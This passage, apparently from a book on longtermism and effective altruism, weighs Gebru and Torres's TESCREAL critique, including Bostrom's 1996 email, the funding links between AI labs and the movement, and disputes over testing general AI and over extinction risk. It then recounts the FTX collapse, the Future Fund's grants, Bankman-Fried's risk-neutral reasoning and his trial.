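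Ancestry alone does not show what people now believe. Galton also devised the statistical concept of correlation, which researchers use to measure racial bias in software. Huxley helped found the World Wildlife Fund in 1961, while he was president of the Eugenics Society, but that is not evidence that its donors support eugenics. A movement's ancestry gives historians a reason to check whether the old values survived, but the evidence has to come from what people say and do now.

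Transhumanists do share one value with eugenicists. Both think that some human traits are better than others and that people should try to have more of the good ones. How bad this is depends on what was wrong with eugenics. If the wrong was forced sterilisation and racial hierarchy, it does not extend to offering willing adults a longer life. If it was ranking people by their abilities, voluntary enhancement is open to the same objection, which many disability-rights advocates make. Torres's prediction that free choice would turn into compulsion could also be right, since parents might feel unable to refuse an enhancement once most of their children's classmates had it. But that argument is about the future effects of a technology, and it does not depend on Huxley's membership of the Eugenics Society.

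Gebru and Torres also argue that first-wave prejudices are "pervasive" in the TESCREAL community. Their evidence includes admiring references to Charles Murray, whose writing on race and intelligence they regard as scientific racism, and a widespread preoccupation with IQ. Torres adds a report in Vox by a former effective altruist, who wrote that the movement's leaders had tested a scoring system that deducted points from members with an IQ below 120 and added points for work on longtermist causes such as AGI safety. Bostrom's list of existential risks included "dysgenic pressures", the possibility that less intelligent people would have more children until the species became "less brainy but more fertile". Torres also cites Singer's 1980s book *Should the Baby Live?*, which defends ending the lives of some severely disabled newborns.

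Singer's example concerns the value of disabled people's lives. It is evidence about what the ideas contain rather than where they came from, so it doesn't depend on a link to Galton. Bostrom's example is weaker evidence than it looks. He went on to say that the trend might not hold, or that parents might use genetic engineering to have more intelligent children, though the second possibility will not reassure anyone worried about eugenics.

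The larger weakness is how Torres found the examples. "Once you start looking for them, they show up everywhere," Torres told Gebru. A search for offensive remarks will find them in any community with thousands of members and decades of online archives, but it cannot show how common they are. Measuring that would take a survey, or a comparison with other groups of similar education and wealth. It is also hard to describe effective altruists who send bed nets to children in Malawi and Congo as wanting the unfit to have fewer descendants. Beckstead's remark about saving lives in rich countries is closer to what Gebru and Torres have in mind.

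### Bostrom's email

The most damaging example came from the Extropians' mailing list. In 1996 Bostrom, then a 23-year-old graduate student at the London School of Economics, wrote to the list in praise of stating things bluntly and offensively. His example was that Black people were "more stupid than whites", a sentence he said he liked and thought true. He said he meant that Black people had a lower average IQ, and that he did not dislike them. He then used a racial slur to illustrate how most people would hear the remark.

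Truthdig's *Nick Bostrom, Longtermism, and the Eternal Return of Eugenics* relates that Torres came across the email in 2022. Bostrom heard that somebody was searching the archive for embarrassing material and published the email himself on 9 January 2023, with an apology. He called it disgusting, said it did not represent his views "then or now", and said he had apologised for the slur within a day of writing it. Vice's *Prominent AI Philosopher and 'Father' of Longtermism Sent Very Racist Email* reports that he attributed differences in cognitive capacity to unequal access to education, nutrients and basic healthcare. He left it to others to debate whether genes also contributed to differences between groups. He rejected eugenics "as the term is commonly understood" but noted that bioethicists sometimes use the word more broadly, to include practices such as genetic screening for parents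 undergoing IVF.

Many readers thought the apology made things worse because Bostrom, rather than calling the racist claim false, declined to rule out a genetic version of it. Torres accused him of apologising for the slur without withdrawing the claim, and noted that he later complained on his website of "a swarm of bloodthirsty mosquitoes" distracting him from what was important.

The Centre for Effective Altruism, the movement's main coordinating body, condemned Bostrom's words as "reckless" and "reprehensible" in a statement that began with the belief that all people count equally. Members argued about the statement on the movement's forum, where it drew 155 comments. *A personal response to Nick Bostrom's apology* was one of the critical posts from inside the movement, written by someone who found debate about race and IQ so hard that they did not plan to join any long exchange in the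 comments. An Oxford student told the newspaper Cherwell that the email had "tainted" her time there. The university condemned the views and opened an investigation. According to an update Bostrom (2023) later added to his apology, the investigation concluded that August that he was not a racist and that the apology was sincere.

The email Bostrom wrote at 23 and his answer in 2023, at 49, are evidence about him. Both belong in a history of longtermism because he had so much influence on the movement, but neither bears on whether future people matter morally. His passage on dysgenic pressures is more relevant to longtermist ideas because he put it in a founding text on existential risk. Later lists of the dangers usually lead with engineered pandemics and AI, and someone who works on either can drop that passage without changing anything else.

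### Overlapping people and money

Gebru and Torres's claims about connections between people and organizations are better supported. For years Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute shared offices with the Centre for Effective Altruism. Jaan Tallinn, a technology investor, was an early backer of the AI company DeepMind and co-founded the Future of Life Institute and a Cambridge centre for the study of existential risk. Musk and Thiel also invested in DeepMind, then joined Altman and others to start OpenAI. Some of OpenAI's staff left to found Anthropic, which received hundreds of millions of dollars from Bankman-Fried.

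This helps to explain how the race began. Gebru remembers many AI researchers laughing when Musk said that AI might summon a demon. Investors who backed AGI in those years needed an unusual idea of what it could do, and this network supplied one. The network explains less well what came later, when Microsoft and Google could see a product to sell. Torres grants that profit drives both companies but calls the ideology "no less integral". Examples of companies that had the same money and talent but no believers, and chose not to pursue AGI, would support that claim, but Torres's article gives none.

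The paper lists Musk, Thiel, Altman, Andreessen, Bankman-Fried and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz together as influential billionaires, and says the group has contributed tens of billions of dollars to the bundle. This total combines money spent for different purposes. Moskovitz's donations have bought malaria nets and paid for research on controlling AI, while Andreessen invests in companies that he wants to move faster.

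Gebru and Torres concede that many people working on AGI do not know how close they are to these ideas and do not hold them. This caveat is sensible, but it makes the theory difficult to test. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio spent decades in machine learning outside the bundle before they began to warn about extinction. Gebru attributes Bengio's change of mind to a conversation with Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, and Hinton's to his former student Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI. She may be right, but if talking to a member is enough to explain a person's views, then few researchers' independent judgement could count against the theory, because nearly everyone in the field has talked to a member.

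### One utopia, opposite demands

Torres sees a religion in the network's goals, with a heaven that people build for themselves, immortality through frozen bodies or uploaded minds, and a machine that will be either a god or a demon. There is plenty to support the comparison. Bostrom has signed up to have his body frozen, Altman joined the waiting list of a company that hopes to preserve brains for uploading, and Kurzweil has written of intelligence spreading out to "wake up" the universe. In the paper, Gebru and Torres call the promised utopia and the feared apocalypse "two sides of the same coin".

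A forecast about AI can resemble a prophecy and still be true. Whether a more capable AI would escape its makers' control depends on how it works, and people can examine that question regardless of what believers get out of the answer. The comparison to prophecy is more useful against the promise that superintelligence will solve humanity's problems than against the warning that it could escape control. Jaiswal argues that hunger and war do not persist simply because people lack intelligence, so a superintelligent machine would not end them by itself. Ending them takes cooperation and changes in who holds power.

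Some members of the bundle want to build AGI as fast as possible and others want to stop, which is an obvious difficulty for grouping them together. Torres answers that "doomers" such as Yudkowsky and accelerationists such as Andreessen want the same future but disagree about how likely AGI is to kill everyone. Torres later wrote that effective altruism and effective accelerationism, the online movement for building AI at full speed, have "more or less identical" visions of the future. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* quotes this line with approval.

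The critique has some merit, since Andreessen and Yudkowsky evidently share an idea of a good outcome. Andreessen has written of AI taking humanity to the stars. In a Time article, Yudkowsky accepted some risk of nuclear war to stop AGI, and when someone asked how many people could die to prevent it, he answered that enough should survive to repopulate the Earth, because there would then still be a chance of reaching the stars.

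However, they disagree about more than the odds. Bostrom showed in his 2003 argument about delay that the prospect of a settled galaxy favours caution if every possible future person counts, and haste if only people alive now do. People who agree about both the utopia and the probability of doom can therefore still disagree about whether to build the machine, because they hold different views in population ethics. Other members of the seven movements do not share this picture of the future at all. For example, someone who became an effective altruist to help factory-farmed hens may have no opinion about settling space.

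The essayist Ozy Brennan, who writes from within effective altruism, gives the concept some credit in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*. Brennan compares it to the term "liberal democracy", which an outsider would need to understand American political arguments, because Americans take for granted that citizens elect their leaders and may criticise them. People in Silicon Valley also share assumptions that they may not notice, and the acronym can help outsiders see them. But Brennan objects that Torres confuses the premises of a conversation with the beliefs of each person in it. An effective altruist, for example, may find the arguments about dangerous AI convincing and have no wish to become posthuman.

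Brennan's comparison also shows the limits of the label. Knowing that Andreessen and Yudkowsky are both "TESCREALists" does not help anyone predict how they would vote on a bill to license AI laboratories, just as knowing that two senators are both liberal democrats does not help predict how they will vote on a tax. A legislator who relied on the label would expect the two men to be on the same side of the AI bill.

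### Testing a machine that is meant to do everything

These objections do not affect the claim about testing, which does not depend on anyone's intellectual ancestry or social connections. When engineers certify a bridge or a drug, they first specify its purpose and the conditions it will face. They then test it under those conditions and tell users what it must not be used for. Gebru and Torres argue that a company selling a system meant for any purpose has skipped the first step, so it cannot design tests to show which uses are safe. The size of the training data makes this worse, because developers cannot document, or even understand, that much text.

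AI developers also define AGI differently. OpenAI's charter describes it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition sets a level of performance but doesn't name a use, so a tester could confirm that a system had reached that level and still not know whether a hospital should let the system advise patients.

Developers and outside evaluators can partly answer this objection. They can test a general system for particular dangers, such as whether it can break into computers or help someone make a biological weapon, without a list of approved uses. A hospital can run its own trial for its own purpose. Society already uses general tools, including electricity and the personal computer, that no one ever certified for every use. But tests for particular dangers cannot establish that there are no others, and a tester may not think to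 look for the one that matters. The claim that such a system "cannot be appropriately tested" is therefore right if it means that no set of tests could justify calling the system safe for everything, but too strong if it means that testing is useless.

Many of the people the paper criticises would agree. Yudkowsky wants to stop because he thinks humanity would get only one attempt at a superintelligence, with no chance to learn from a failed test. In 2023 an open letter from the Future of Life Institute called for a pause of at least six months on training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Gebru opposed the letter, partly because Musk signed it and then announced an AI company of his own. She proposed making developers disclose their training data, get people's consent before using their work, and stop exploiting the workers who label the data. These measures would slow the companies too.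 The two sides distrust the same systems for different reasons, but a government could adopt both sets of rules without contradiction.

### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Gebru's sharpest criticism of AI safety is that it draws attention away from people whom AI is already hurting. She cited Kenyan workers who filtered disturbing text for ChatGPT, one of whom said that five months of the work left him in such a state that he lost his family. She also cited teachers who accused students of cheating based on unreliable detection software. She says that when CNN asked Hinton about her concerns, he called them minuscule compared with his.

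This complaint contains several claims that need different evidence. One is that people who hear about extinction will worry less about bias or lost jobs. Another concerns resources such as grants, researchers and legislators' time. In the paper, Gebru and Torres concentrate on accountability, arguing that a company can call itself a safety organisation guarding humanity's future while it releases unsafe products and concentrates power.

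Political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested the claim about the public in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), published in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences. In three online survey experiments, they showed news headlines to 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Some headlines described AI as a catastrophic threat to humanity, some described its present effects on society, such as bias, and others described its benefits. Participants then said how concerned they were about various risks.

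Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which concerned participants much more than extinction did. If the headlines had changed nothing, their failure to distract anyone would have meant little, but they did shift opinion. With a sample this large, the experiments would probably have detected a distraction effect of any practical size. Gilardi concluded, in the University of Zurich's announcement, that public debate "shouldn't be 'either-or'".

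Participants in such an experiment see a few headlines and answer questions within minutes, while Gebru is mostly concerned about years of coverage and what happens to money and power. People can stay just as worried about biased software while newspapers cover it less and governments send their best officials to summits on superintelligence. Testing this would require counting articles, grants, laws and staff over time and comparing them with what would have happened without the warnings, which is hard to estimate. *Attention on existential risk from AI*, a post on the effective altruists' forum, concludes that the attention probably has not taken resources from current harms, though its readers had an interest in that conclusion. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on LessWrong, goes further, treating Hoes and Gilardi's finding as proof that the claim "simply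 is not true", which is more than a survey of individual opinion can show.

A later study suggests that extinction is a poor topic for any campaign. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and argued that talk of extinction had not produced lasting public mobilisation. They think this is because people are reluctant to think about death, find exponential growth hard to imagine, and see no connection to their own lives. Concern rose when messages dealt with jobs, relationships and mental health. This fits Hoes and Gilardi's finding that people care more about immediate harms, and makes it unlikely that warnings of extinction have distracted the public from those harms.

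The accountability claim is the most plausible of the three, though no survey can settle it. Gebru cites OpenAI, which asked the American Congress for regulation and then said it might have to leave the European Union when Europe proposed some. Such a company gains from talking about distant dangers, whether or not they are real. That is a reason to judge it by how it responds to proposed rules, but not to dismiss researchers outside the companies who raise the same dangers and gain nothing from doing so.

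### Where the label went

The term spread well beyond the journal. Time explained it in a profile of Gebru, and the media scholar Ethan Zuckerman used it in a Prospect essay to complain that quarrels between doomers and accelerationists were hiding the question of whom AI includes and excludes. The journalist David Z. Morris used the bundle to interpret Bankman-Fried, and his *What is TESCREALism?* referred to a "cult" and to "crypto-authoritarian ideologies". R. U. Sirius, a veteran of 1990s cyberculture, interviewed Torres at length. His introduction to *TESCREALism. Has The Silicon Valley Ruling Class Gone To Crazy Town?* kept some distance from the idea, saying that the bundle "claims to link" the movements into "a sort-of singular force".

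People who use the word "TESCREAL" do not always repeat the paper's caveats. Globaia does in *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*, an illustrated website for general readers, where it warns in the notes that not everyone associated with the ideologies believes all the views it describes. On social media, people more often use the word as an insult for anyone rich who talks about the future.

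Torres gives three reasons for leaving longtermism: reading scholars who were not white men, finding the population ethics weaker than expected, and studying utopian movements that turned violent. Torres distinguishes "long-term thinking" about climate change or nuclear waste from a duty to fill the universe with people. By 2026 Torres was an activist and podcast host as well as a historian of ideas, and had also begun criticizing the wealth of Anthropic's founders and staff. The First Monday paper argues that nobody should be trying to build AGI, a position closer to Yudkowsky's than to Andreessen's.

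## The collapse of FTX

Sam Bankman-Fried, one of the billionaires named in Gebru and Torres's April 2024 paper, had just received a 25-year prison sentence when it was published. He had been effective altruism's most famous convert, and effective altruists had expected him to become their largest donor. His fraud made the movement notorious among people who had never read a philosopher's objection to it. Torres had used imaginary cases involving buttons and presidents to illustrate a worry about what a ruthless maximiser might do. Bankman-Fried's trial provided a real case, in which witnesses described his moral reasoning under oath.

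### A convert to earning to give

In 2012 William MacAskill, then a doctoral student recruiting for the new effective altruism movement, had lunch in Cambridge, Massachusetts, with Sam Bankman-Fried, an MIT physics undergraduate who wanted to know how to help farmed animals. MacAskill explained earning to give, which means taking a highly paid job in order to donate the salary. Bankman-Fried went to work for the trading firm Jane Street and gave away about half of what he earned there.

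He left in 2017, worked briefly for the Centre for Effective Altruism, and founded Alameda Research, a cryptocurrency trading firm. Many of its first employees were effective altruists, and wealthy supporters of the movement lent it money. Its early profits came from buying bitcoin in America and selling it in Japan, where it cost more. In 2019 he opened FTX, an exchange that held customers' money while they traded. He told customers and investors that Alameda got no special treatment there.

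By January 2022 investors valued FTX at $32 billion. That month the economist Tyler Cowen introduced its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, as perhaps "the world's leading practitioner of earning money to give it away" in *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism* (2022). Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, who interviewed Bankman-Fried the same year, called him the biggest single source of funding committed to effective altruist and longtermist projects.

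### What the Future Fund paid for

The FTX Future Fund, through which Bankman-Fried gave to longtermist causes, opened at the end of February 2022. It planned to distribute at least $100 million that year and as much as $1 billion, according to The Block's *FTX Foundation's Future Fund team resigns, condemns exchange's behavior*. Nick Beckstead, whose dissertation Torres had attacked, left Open Philanthropy to run it. His small staff included Avital Balwit, who had written the main reply to Torres, and MacAskill advised them.

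The fund gave more than a hundred "regrantors" budgets of between $100,000 and a few million dollars each, to award to anyone they thought promising. Staff checked these choices for possible harm and conflicts of interest, usually within 72 hours. An open call drew more than 1,700 applications in three weeks, and the fund accepted 69 of them. The staff also made 25 grants and investments of their own, totaling $73 million, more than the regrantors' awards and the open call combined.

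By the middle of the year the fund had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million.

| Area | Grants and investments | Sum | Share of the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective altruism itself | 61 | $34 million | 26% |
| Pandemics and recovery from catastrophe | 30 | $30 million | 23% |
| Artificial intelligence | 76 | $20 million | 15% |
| Everything else | 95 | $48 million | 36% |

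The total had reached about $160 million by September. AI received more grants than any other area but less money than two other areas. Regrantors chose 60 of the 76 grants, at an average of about $180,000, and much of this money therefore went to individuals and small groups. The order of priorities matches Bankman-Fried's answer when Cowen asked where he would give his next million dollars. He named pandemic preparedness first, particularly a lobbying group in which he disclosed that his brother was heavily involved.

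Sam Bankman-Fried's largest investment in AI was separate from the FTX Future Fund. In the spring of 2022 he bought about $500 million of shares in Anthropic, which was then a year old. Critics often cite this purchase as a gift from effective altruism to an AI company, but the managers of the FTX bankruptcy sold the shares in 2024 for more than $1.3 billion to repay creditors.

### Nine days in November

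On 2 November 2022 the news site CoinDesk published details of Alameda's balance sheet, much of which consisted of FTT, a token that FTX had created. Four days later the head of Binance, a rival exchange, announced that he would sell his company's FTT. Customers rushed to withdraw their deposits from FTX, which could not pay them because Alameda had used about $8 billion of their money. FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November.

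The Future Fund's team, which included Beckstead, Aschenbrenner, MacAskill and Balwit, had resigned the day before. In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, they announced that they could no longer process grants and had "fundamental questions about the legitimacy and integrity of the business operations" behind the fund. Reynolds (2022) reported in *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried's charity FTX Future Fund have quit* that they were "devastated" that the fund would probably not honour many grants it had already committed to. Some recipients had planned a year's work around money they would not receive.

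Prosecutors charged Bankman-Fried that December. His three closest colleagues, Caroline Ellison, Gary Wang and Nishad Singh, pleaded guilty and testified against him. In November 2023 a jury convicted him on seven counts of fraud, conspiracy and money laundering. On 28 March 2024 Judge Lewis Kaplan sentenced him to 25 years in prison and ordered him to forfeit $11 billion.

Bankman-Fried has been fighting the verdict ever since. Kaplan refused him a new trial in April 2026, according to Molly White's *Second Circuit rejects Sam Bankman-Fried's appeal*. The appeals court upheld the conviction on 12 June, describing the government's evidence as "conservatively stated, robust" (AP, 2026). He had applied for a presidential pardon that same week, according to ABC News' *Sam Bankman-Fried loses appeal of fraud conviction in FTX case* (2026). In September he asked the Supreme Court to take the case.

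*Sam Bankman-Fried asks Supreme Court to overturn fraud conviction* (The Block, 2026) reports that his petition argues FTX was only short of cash, always had enough assets to repay customers, and has now repaid them with substantial interest. The claim about repayment is true in dollars, but the bankruptcy valued deposits at the prices of November 2022, when the market was close to its lowest point. A customer who had left one bitcoin with FTX got back about $17,000 plus interest, when bitcoin was selling for several times that.

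The appeals court thought it did not matter legally whether Bankman-Fried expected his customers to lose money. It relied on *Kousisis v. United States*, a 2025 Supreme Court decision under which someone can commit wire fraud without intending to leave the victim poorer. Most people would likewise say that a clerk who takes money from the till, wins at the races and puts it back before closing has still stolen it. Bankman-Fried's expectations are therefore relevant to how he reasoned but do not change his guilt.

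### Recovering the gifts

American bankruptcy law allows a failed company's managers to recover gifts it made while insolvent, because the money ought to have gone to its creditors. Charities can be liable even if they accepted the gift in good faith. Recipients of FTX money therefore risked having to return grants they had received, as well as losing those they had been promised.

The largest known repayment by an effective altruist body came from Effective Ventures, the legal parent of the Centre for Effective Altruism, 80,000 Hours and Giving What We Can. In December 2023 its *EV updates* announced that its American and British charities had paid the bankruptcy estate $26,786,503, equal to everything they had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. The British charity's share was $4,246,503, according to the Charity Commission, the regulator for England and Wales, as quoted in the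 forum post *habryka's quick takes*. That leaves $22,540,000 for the American charity. Effective Ventures said that no other donor's gift had gone towards the settlement without that donor's support. It also announced that it would break up and make its projects independent.

AI safety groups had also received money from FTX. Within weeks of the collapse, the Alignment Research Center, a small institute in Berkeley, said it would return a $1.25 million grant, saying that the money morally belonged to FTX's customers and creditors. In 2023 the estate's lawyers went to court to get records of $6.5 million that FTX had given the Center for AI Safety the year before.

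Charities returned a modest amount of money relative to the field's needs. Researchers lost far more in expected funding, because the FTX Future Fund had talked of spending up to a billion dollars a year.

### Double or nothing

In the 2022 interview, Bankman-Fried agreed that he was a fairly pure Benthamite, meaning a utilitarian in the tradition of Jeremy Bentham. Cowen then asked whether a Benthamite should be risk-neutral about social welfare, which means valuing a gamble at its expected value, however likely it is to end badly. Bankman-Fried said yes, and that he felt very strongly about it.

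Cowen then proposed a game. With a probability of 51% a second Earth appears somewhere else, and with a probability of 49% everything disappears. Would he play, and would he keep on playing? The expected result of one round is

0.51 × 2 Earths + 0.49 × 0 Earths = 1.02 Earths,

which is better than the one Earth available to someone who refuses. The same reasoning applies to every later round, with all the Earths won so far as the stake. After *n* rounds the expected number of Earths is 1.02ⁿ, but the chance that anything at all survives is 0.51ⁿ.

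| Rounds played | Chance that anything survives | Earths if it does | Expected number of Earths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 2 | 1.02 |
| 5 | 3.5% | 32 | 1.10 |
| 10 | 0.12% | 1,024 | 1.22 |
| 20 | 0.00014% | 1,048,576 | 1.49 |

After ten rounds the risk-neutral player has raised the expected value by 22%, but the chance that he has destroyed the world is 839 in 840. Because each further round raises the expected value by another 2%, he keeps playing, and is certain to lose everything eventually.

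Bankman-Fried first objected that the second Earth must not be one that humans would have settled anyway, and he wondered how anyone could know that the odds were real. Cowen told him to assume all that and asked whether he wouldn't be gambling the world out of existence. Cowen compared the game to the St Petersburg paradox, an eighteenth-century puzzle about a bet that has an infinite expected payoff but that no sensible person would pay much to take. "Well, not necessarily," Bankman-Fried replied, since the result might be "an enormously valuable existence". He never plainly agreed to play, but he never declined either. When Cowen asked which implications of utilitarianism he would refuse to accept, he would not name one and said only that the mathematics becomes confusing once infinite amounts of happiness are possible.

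Philosophers close to him knew the problem well. It is related to the problem of fanaticism, which Beckstead's dissertation had left unsolved. Someone familiar with expected value theory could read the exchange as him acknowledging that the puzzle was hard.

An extra dollar is worth less to a person the more money she has, so someone spending on herself has good reason to avoid big gambles. But the ten-thousandth bednet protects a child about as well as the first, so a donor who cares only about the children can sensibly accept risks that a consumer should refuse. Bankman-Fried applied this argument to himself, and it is sound for a small donor.

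The argument for taking large financial risks in order to give more applied much less well to Bankman-Fried than to a small donor. If a small donor loses everything, other donors are still there, but Bankman-Fried was the largest committed funder of several causes, and his ruin would take away much of their income at once. The second $10 billion would also have been harder to spend well than the first. He disputed this, telling Cowen that he could see how to spend billions of dollars a year "extremely effectively". Even if he was right, his calculation left out the harm that failure would do to others, such as the loss of customers' savings and the damage to the reputation of the causes he supported.

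A professional gambler offered Cowen's odds would not stake everything. Under the Kelly criterion, the usual rule for making money grow over many bets, the gambler would stake the difference between the chances of winning and losing, here 51% minus 49%, or 2% of their money. Ten straight losses would then cost about 18% of the total. Bankman-Fried, who had worked at Jane Street, understood such rules but had argued publicly that an altruist should bet much more than the Kelly amount.

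None of this justifies theft. A person can be risk-neutral with his own fortune and still think he may not take anyone else's, so the interview is evidence of Bankman-Fried's appetite for risk but not much evidence about his honesty. The evidence about his honesty came from his trial.

### What the jury heard

Ellison, who had run Alameda and dated Bankman-Fried on and off, told the jury that he was a utilitarian who thought that "the only moral value that mattered was whatever would maximize utility" (Fortune, 2023). She said that rules such as "don't lie" and "don't steal" did not fit into that framework. *FTX founder Sam Bankman-Fried didn't think rules applied to him, ex-girlfriend says* (Katersky, 2023) reports that under his influence she came to accept conduct that she knew was wrong.

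She also described his attitude to risk. He had said he would accept a coin flip that lost him $10 million on tails if heads won him more than $10 million, and she said he ran his businesses the same way (Michigan Public, 2023). White's *The FTX trial, day five* reported a larger version, in which he was "happy to" toss a coin for the survival of the world if the good result was good enough. This is nearly the game he had discussed with Cowen. Judge Kaplan recalled it at the sentencing, describing him as someone prepared to stake "the continued existence of life on earth" on a coin toss. Cowen (2024), in *Be careful what you announce about your expected value maximization*, posted Kaplan's remark beside the passage from his own interview.

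Ellison had a reason to blame Bankman-Fried's philosophy, because she had pleaded guilty and was hoping for a lighter sentence (she later received two years). But her account agrees with what he told Cowen ten months before the collapse, when he was not facing trial.

Other evidence at the trial can be explained without philosophy, and much of it describes what executives in any failing company do when they want to hide losses. When a lender asked about Alameda's finances in 2022, Ellison prepared seven versions of the balance sheet, and Bankman-Fried chose one that hid the firm's borrowing from FTX customers. The exchange advertised an insurance fund whose published size came partly from a random number generator. According to Kaplan, Bankman-Fried knew that customers' money was going into risky investments, political contributions and property in the Bahamas. An expected value calculation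 might conceivably support the investments and contributions, at least in the mind of someone who wanted to make them, but it is hard to see how one could support the property.

### "Mostly a front"

Four days after the bankruptcy, Kelsey Piper, a Vox journalist involved in effective altruism, messaged Bankman-Fried and was surprised when he answered. She asked whether the "ethics stuff" had been "mostly a front". He replied "Yeah", then, as Futurism quotes him, "I mean that's not *all* of it", and added that it was a lot of it. Piper published the exchange the next day.

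Many people on social media took this as a confession that he had never believed in effective altruism. Some members of the movement welcomed that reading, because a fraud who had only pretended to share their ideas was no evidence against the ideas. But *Kelsey Piper's recent interview of SBF*, a post on the movement's forum, pointed out that Piper had been asking whether Bankman-Fried meant what he said in an earlier interview, when he agreed that there are strong moral limits on what a person may do for the greater good. In that context, the "front" was his professed belief in those limits.

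The two readings lead to opposite conclusions about effective altruism. If Bankman-Fried's whole commitment was a pose, effective altruism's ideas explain only why the pose worked. If he was insincere only about the limits he professed, he was a sincere maximiser who had learned to say what respectable effective altruists say. The second reading fits Ellison's testimony and the interview with Cowen better. It also fits his life before he was famous, when he was giving away half his salary at Jane Street.

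His messages are poor evidence for either. Writers on the forum noted that he consistently presented himself as muddled and unlucky, saying that each step had been "in isolation rational and reasonable", an account that could help him as he faced prosecution. He later claimed that he thought he was chatting with a friend. Piper answered that they had never been friends, that he had given on-the-record interviews to other newspapers that week, and that she had emailed him from her Vox account to say she was writing about the conversation. If she is right, he was still trying to shape his public image in those messages.

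### What effective altruists had said about lying

On the day of the bankruptcy, MacAskill wrote on Twitter that if Bankman-Fried had misused customers' money, he had abandoned the principles of the movement. MacAskill could point to warnings from before the scandal. *What We Owe the Future* contains a passage against harming people for the sake of the long term. Ord had written something similar, and in September 2022 Holden Karnofsky had published an essay arguing that maximising any single thing is perilous because people are so unsure what they should maximise. On 17 November, 80,000 Hours added a notice to its interview with Bankman-Fried saying that it no longer endorsed him as an example.

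The movement did not teach its members to lie for good causes, but its leaders gave two different reasons for honesty. The first is practical. People who calculate that a harmful act will do more good than harm are almost always wrong, because they overlook the damage to trust or deceive themselves about the benefits. The second is that such acts may be wrong even when the calculation is right. The second reason gives people grounds to reject fraud even when they believe it would do more good than harm, while someone who accepts only the first may think he is clever enough to spot an exception. Bankman-Fried, a "fairly pure" Benthamite, did not accept the second reason, and his early success in trading encouraged him to disregard the first.

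Effective altruism doesn't require its members to be utilitarians, though in its own surveys a large majority lean towards consequentialism. Thousands of them held views close to Sam Bankman-Fried's and did not steal from anyone. That is somewhat reassuring, but very few of them ever controlled billions of dollars of other people's money. In that position, it would become clear whether they treated the ban on stealing as absolute or as a rule of thumb.

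"The Case for Strong Longtermism," by Greaves and MacAskill, lets high stakes outweigh ordinary constraints when people decide how to spend their own resources. A reader already convinced that his donations might save humanity could extend that argument to a temporary loan from his customers without distorting it much. No evidence at the trial showed that Bankman-Fried reasoned from the paper, and his utilitarianism was older than longtermism. Cowen had heard that Bankman-Fried was arguing with his mother about the repugnant conclusion at 14.

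### The people who left Alameda

The movement's conduct is harder to defend than its doctrine. In 2018 a group of Alameda's managers and staff, many of them effective altruists, tried to remove Bankman-Fried and then left, complaining of reckless trading, chaotic records and dishonesty. Time reported in March 2023 that several of them had shared their concerns with leading figures in the movement, including MacAskill, Beckstead and Karnofsky, in 2018 and 2019. Kerry Vaughan, who had friends among those employees, made a similar claim in public within days of the collapse, and he and others discussed it in the comments under the post by Beckstead and colleagues. He said he was not accusing the leaders of knowing about a fraud at FTX.

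Effective Ventures hired the law firm Mintz to investigate. Mintz conducted dozens of interviews, reviewed tens of thousands of messages and documents, and found no evidence that any employee, project leader or trustee had known of the fraud. Effective Ventures did not publish the investigation, because of confidentiality and legal privilege, so outsiders cannot check its summary. It conceded that "knowledge of criminal activity isn't the only concern". The former Alameda employees had warned that Bankman-Fried was dishonest and took wild risks, which a charity might reasonably want to know before making someone its public face. Their warnings did not mention stolen deposits, since they had resigned before FTX existed.

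In the leaders' defence, the complaints described a quarrel inside a start-up, and Bankman-Fried's later success seemed to prove his critics wrong. Professional investors with more money at risk made the same mistake. Sequoia Capital, a well-known American venture capital firm, put more than $200 million into FTX and lost all of it. But people in the movement, unlike Sequoia's investors, had several friends who had worked for him and resigned over his character.

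### Did the ideas cause the fraud?

Bankman-Fried might well have done what he did even if he had never heard of effective altruism, given his temperament, his industry and the lack of any real supervision at FTX. Plenty of cryptocurrency fraud had no connection to moral philosophy. Alex Mashinsky, who ran the lending company Celsius and is not regarded as a utilitarian, misled his customers about the safety of their deposits in the same years and received a 12-year prison sentence.

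The movement contributed most clearly by supplying Bankman-Fried's first colleagues and early loans, and later a reputation for virtue that made customers and politicians less suspicious. Ellison and Singh were both effective altruists, and people who believed that the profits would go to saving lives had a reason to stay quiet that Mashinsky's employees lacked. The ideas probably mattered because they let Bankman-Fried and the people around him regard the gambling as a duty, which would have made it harder for any of them to stop. They are unlikely to have made him want to gamble.

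The total view and the moral claims of future people had almost nothing to do with the collapse of FTX. A donor who wanted only to buy bednets could have reached the same conclusion by the same reasoning, if he maximised without limits and was neutral about risk. Critics who treated FTX as a refutation of longtermism were criticising the wrong idea. They had better reason to criticise the movement's habit of treating limits on conduct as useful advice rather than binding rules, which began long before the movement turned to the far future.

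### Reputation and trust afterwards

Before FTX collapsed, most Americans had not heard of effective altruism. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that came out of the movement, surveyed about 6,000 American adults in 2022 and asked those who claimed to recognise the term to explain it. Roughly 7% of respondents had heard of it on a generous reading of the answers, and fewer than 3% on a strict one. When the organisation polled the public again after the bankruptcy, few of those who knew of effective altruism mentioned FTX.

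Members of the movement took the collapse much harder. In December 2022 Rethink Priorities asked participants in its regular survey of the movement additional questions about the crisis. Their satisfaction with the community had dropped by half a point to one point on a ten-point scale but was still fairly high. More than half said the crisis had given them concerns about the movement's central organisations, and about as many had concerns about their leaders. Some 31% had lost substantial trust in the movement's leaders and public figures.

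These figures probably understate the loss, because people who had left in disgust were unlikely to fill in the movement's questionnaire. The polls of the public are also limited, because a national sample contains hardly any legislators, newspaper editors or large donors, the people most likely to have followed the trial and to remember which movement the defendant belonged to.

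## The charge that a wealthy few decide for everyone

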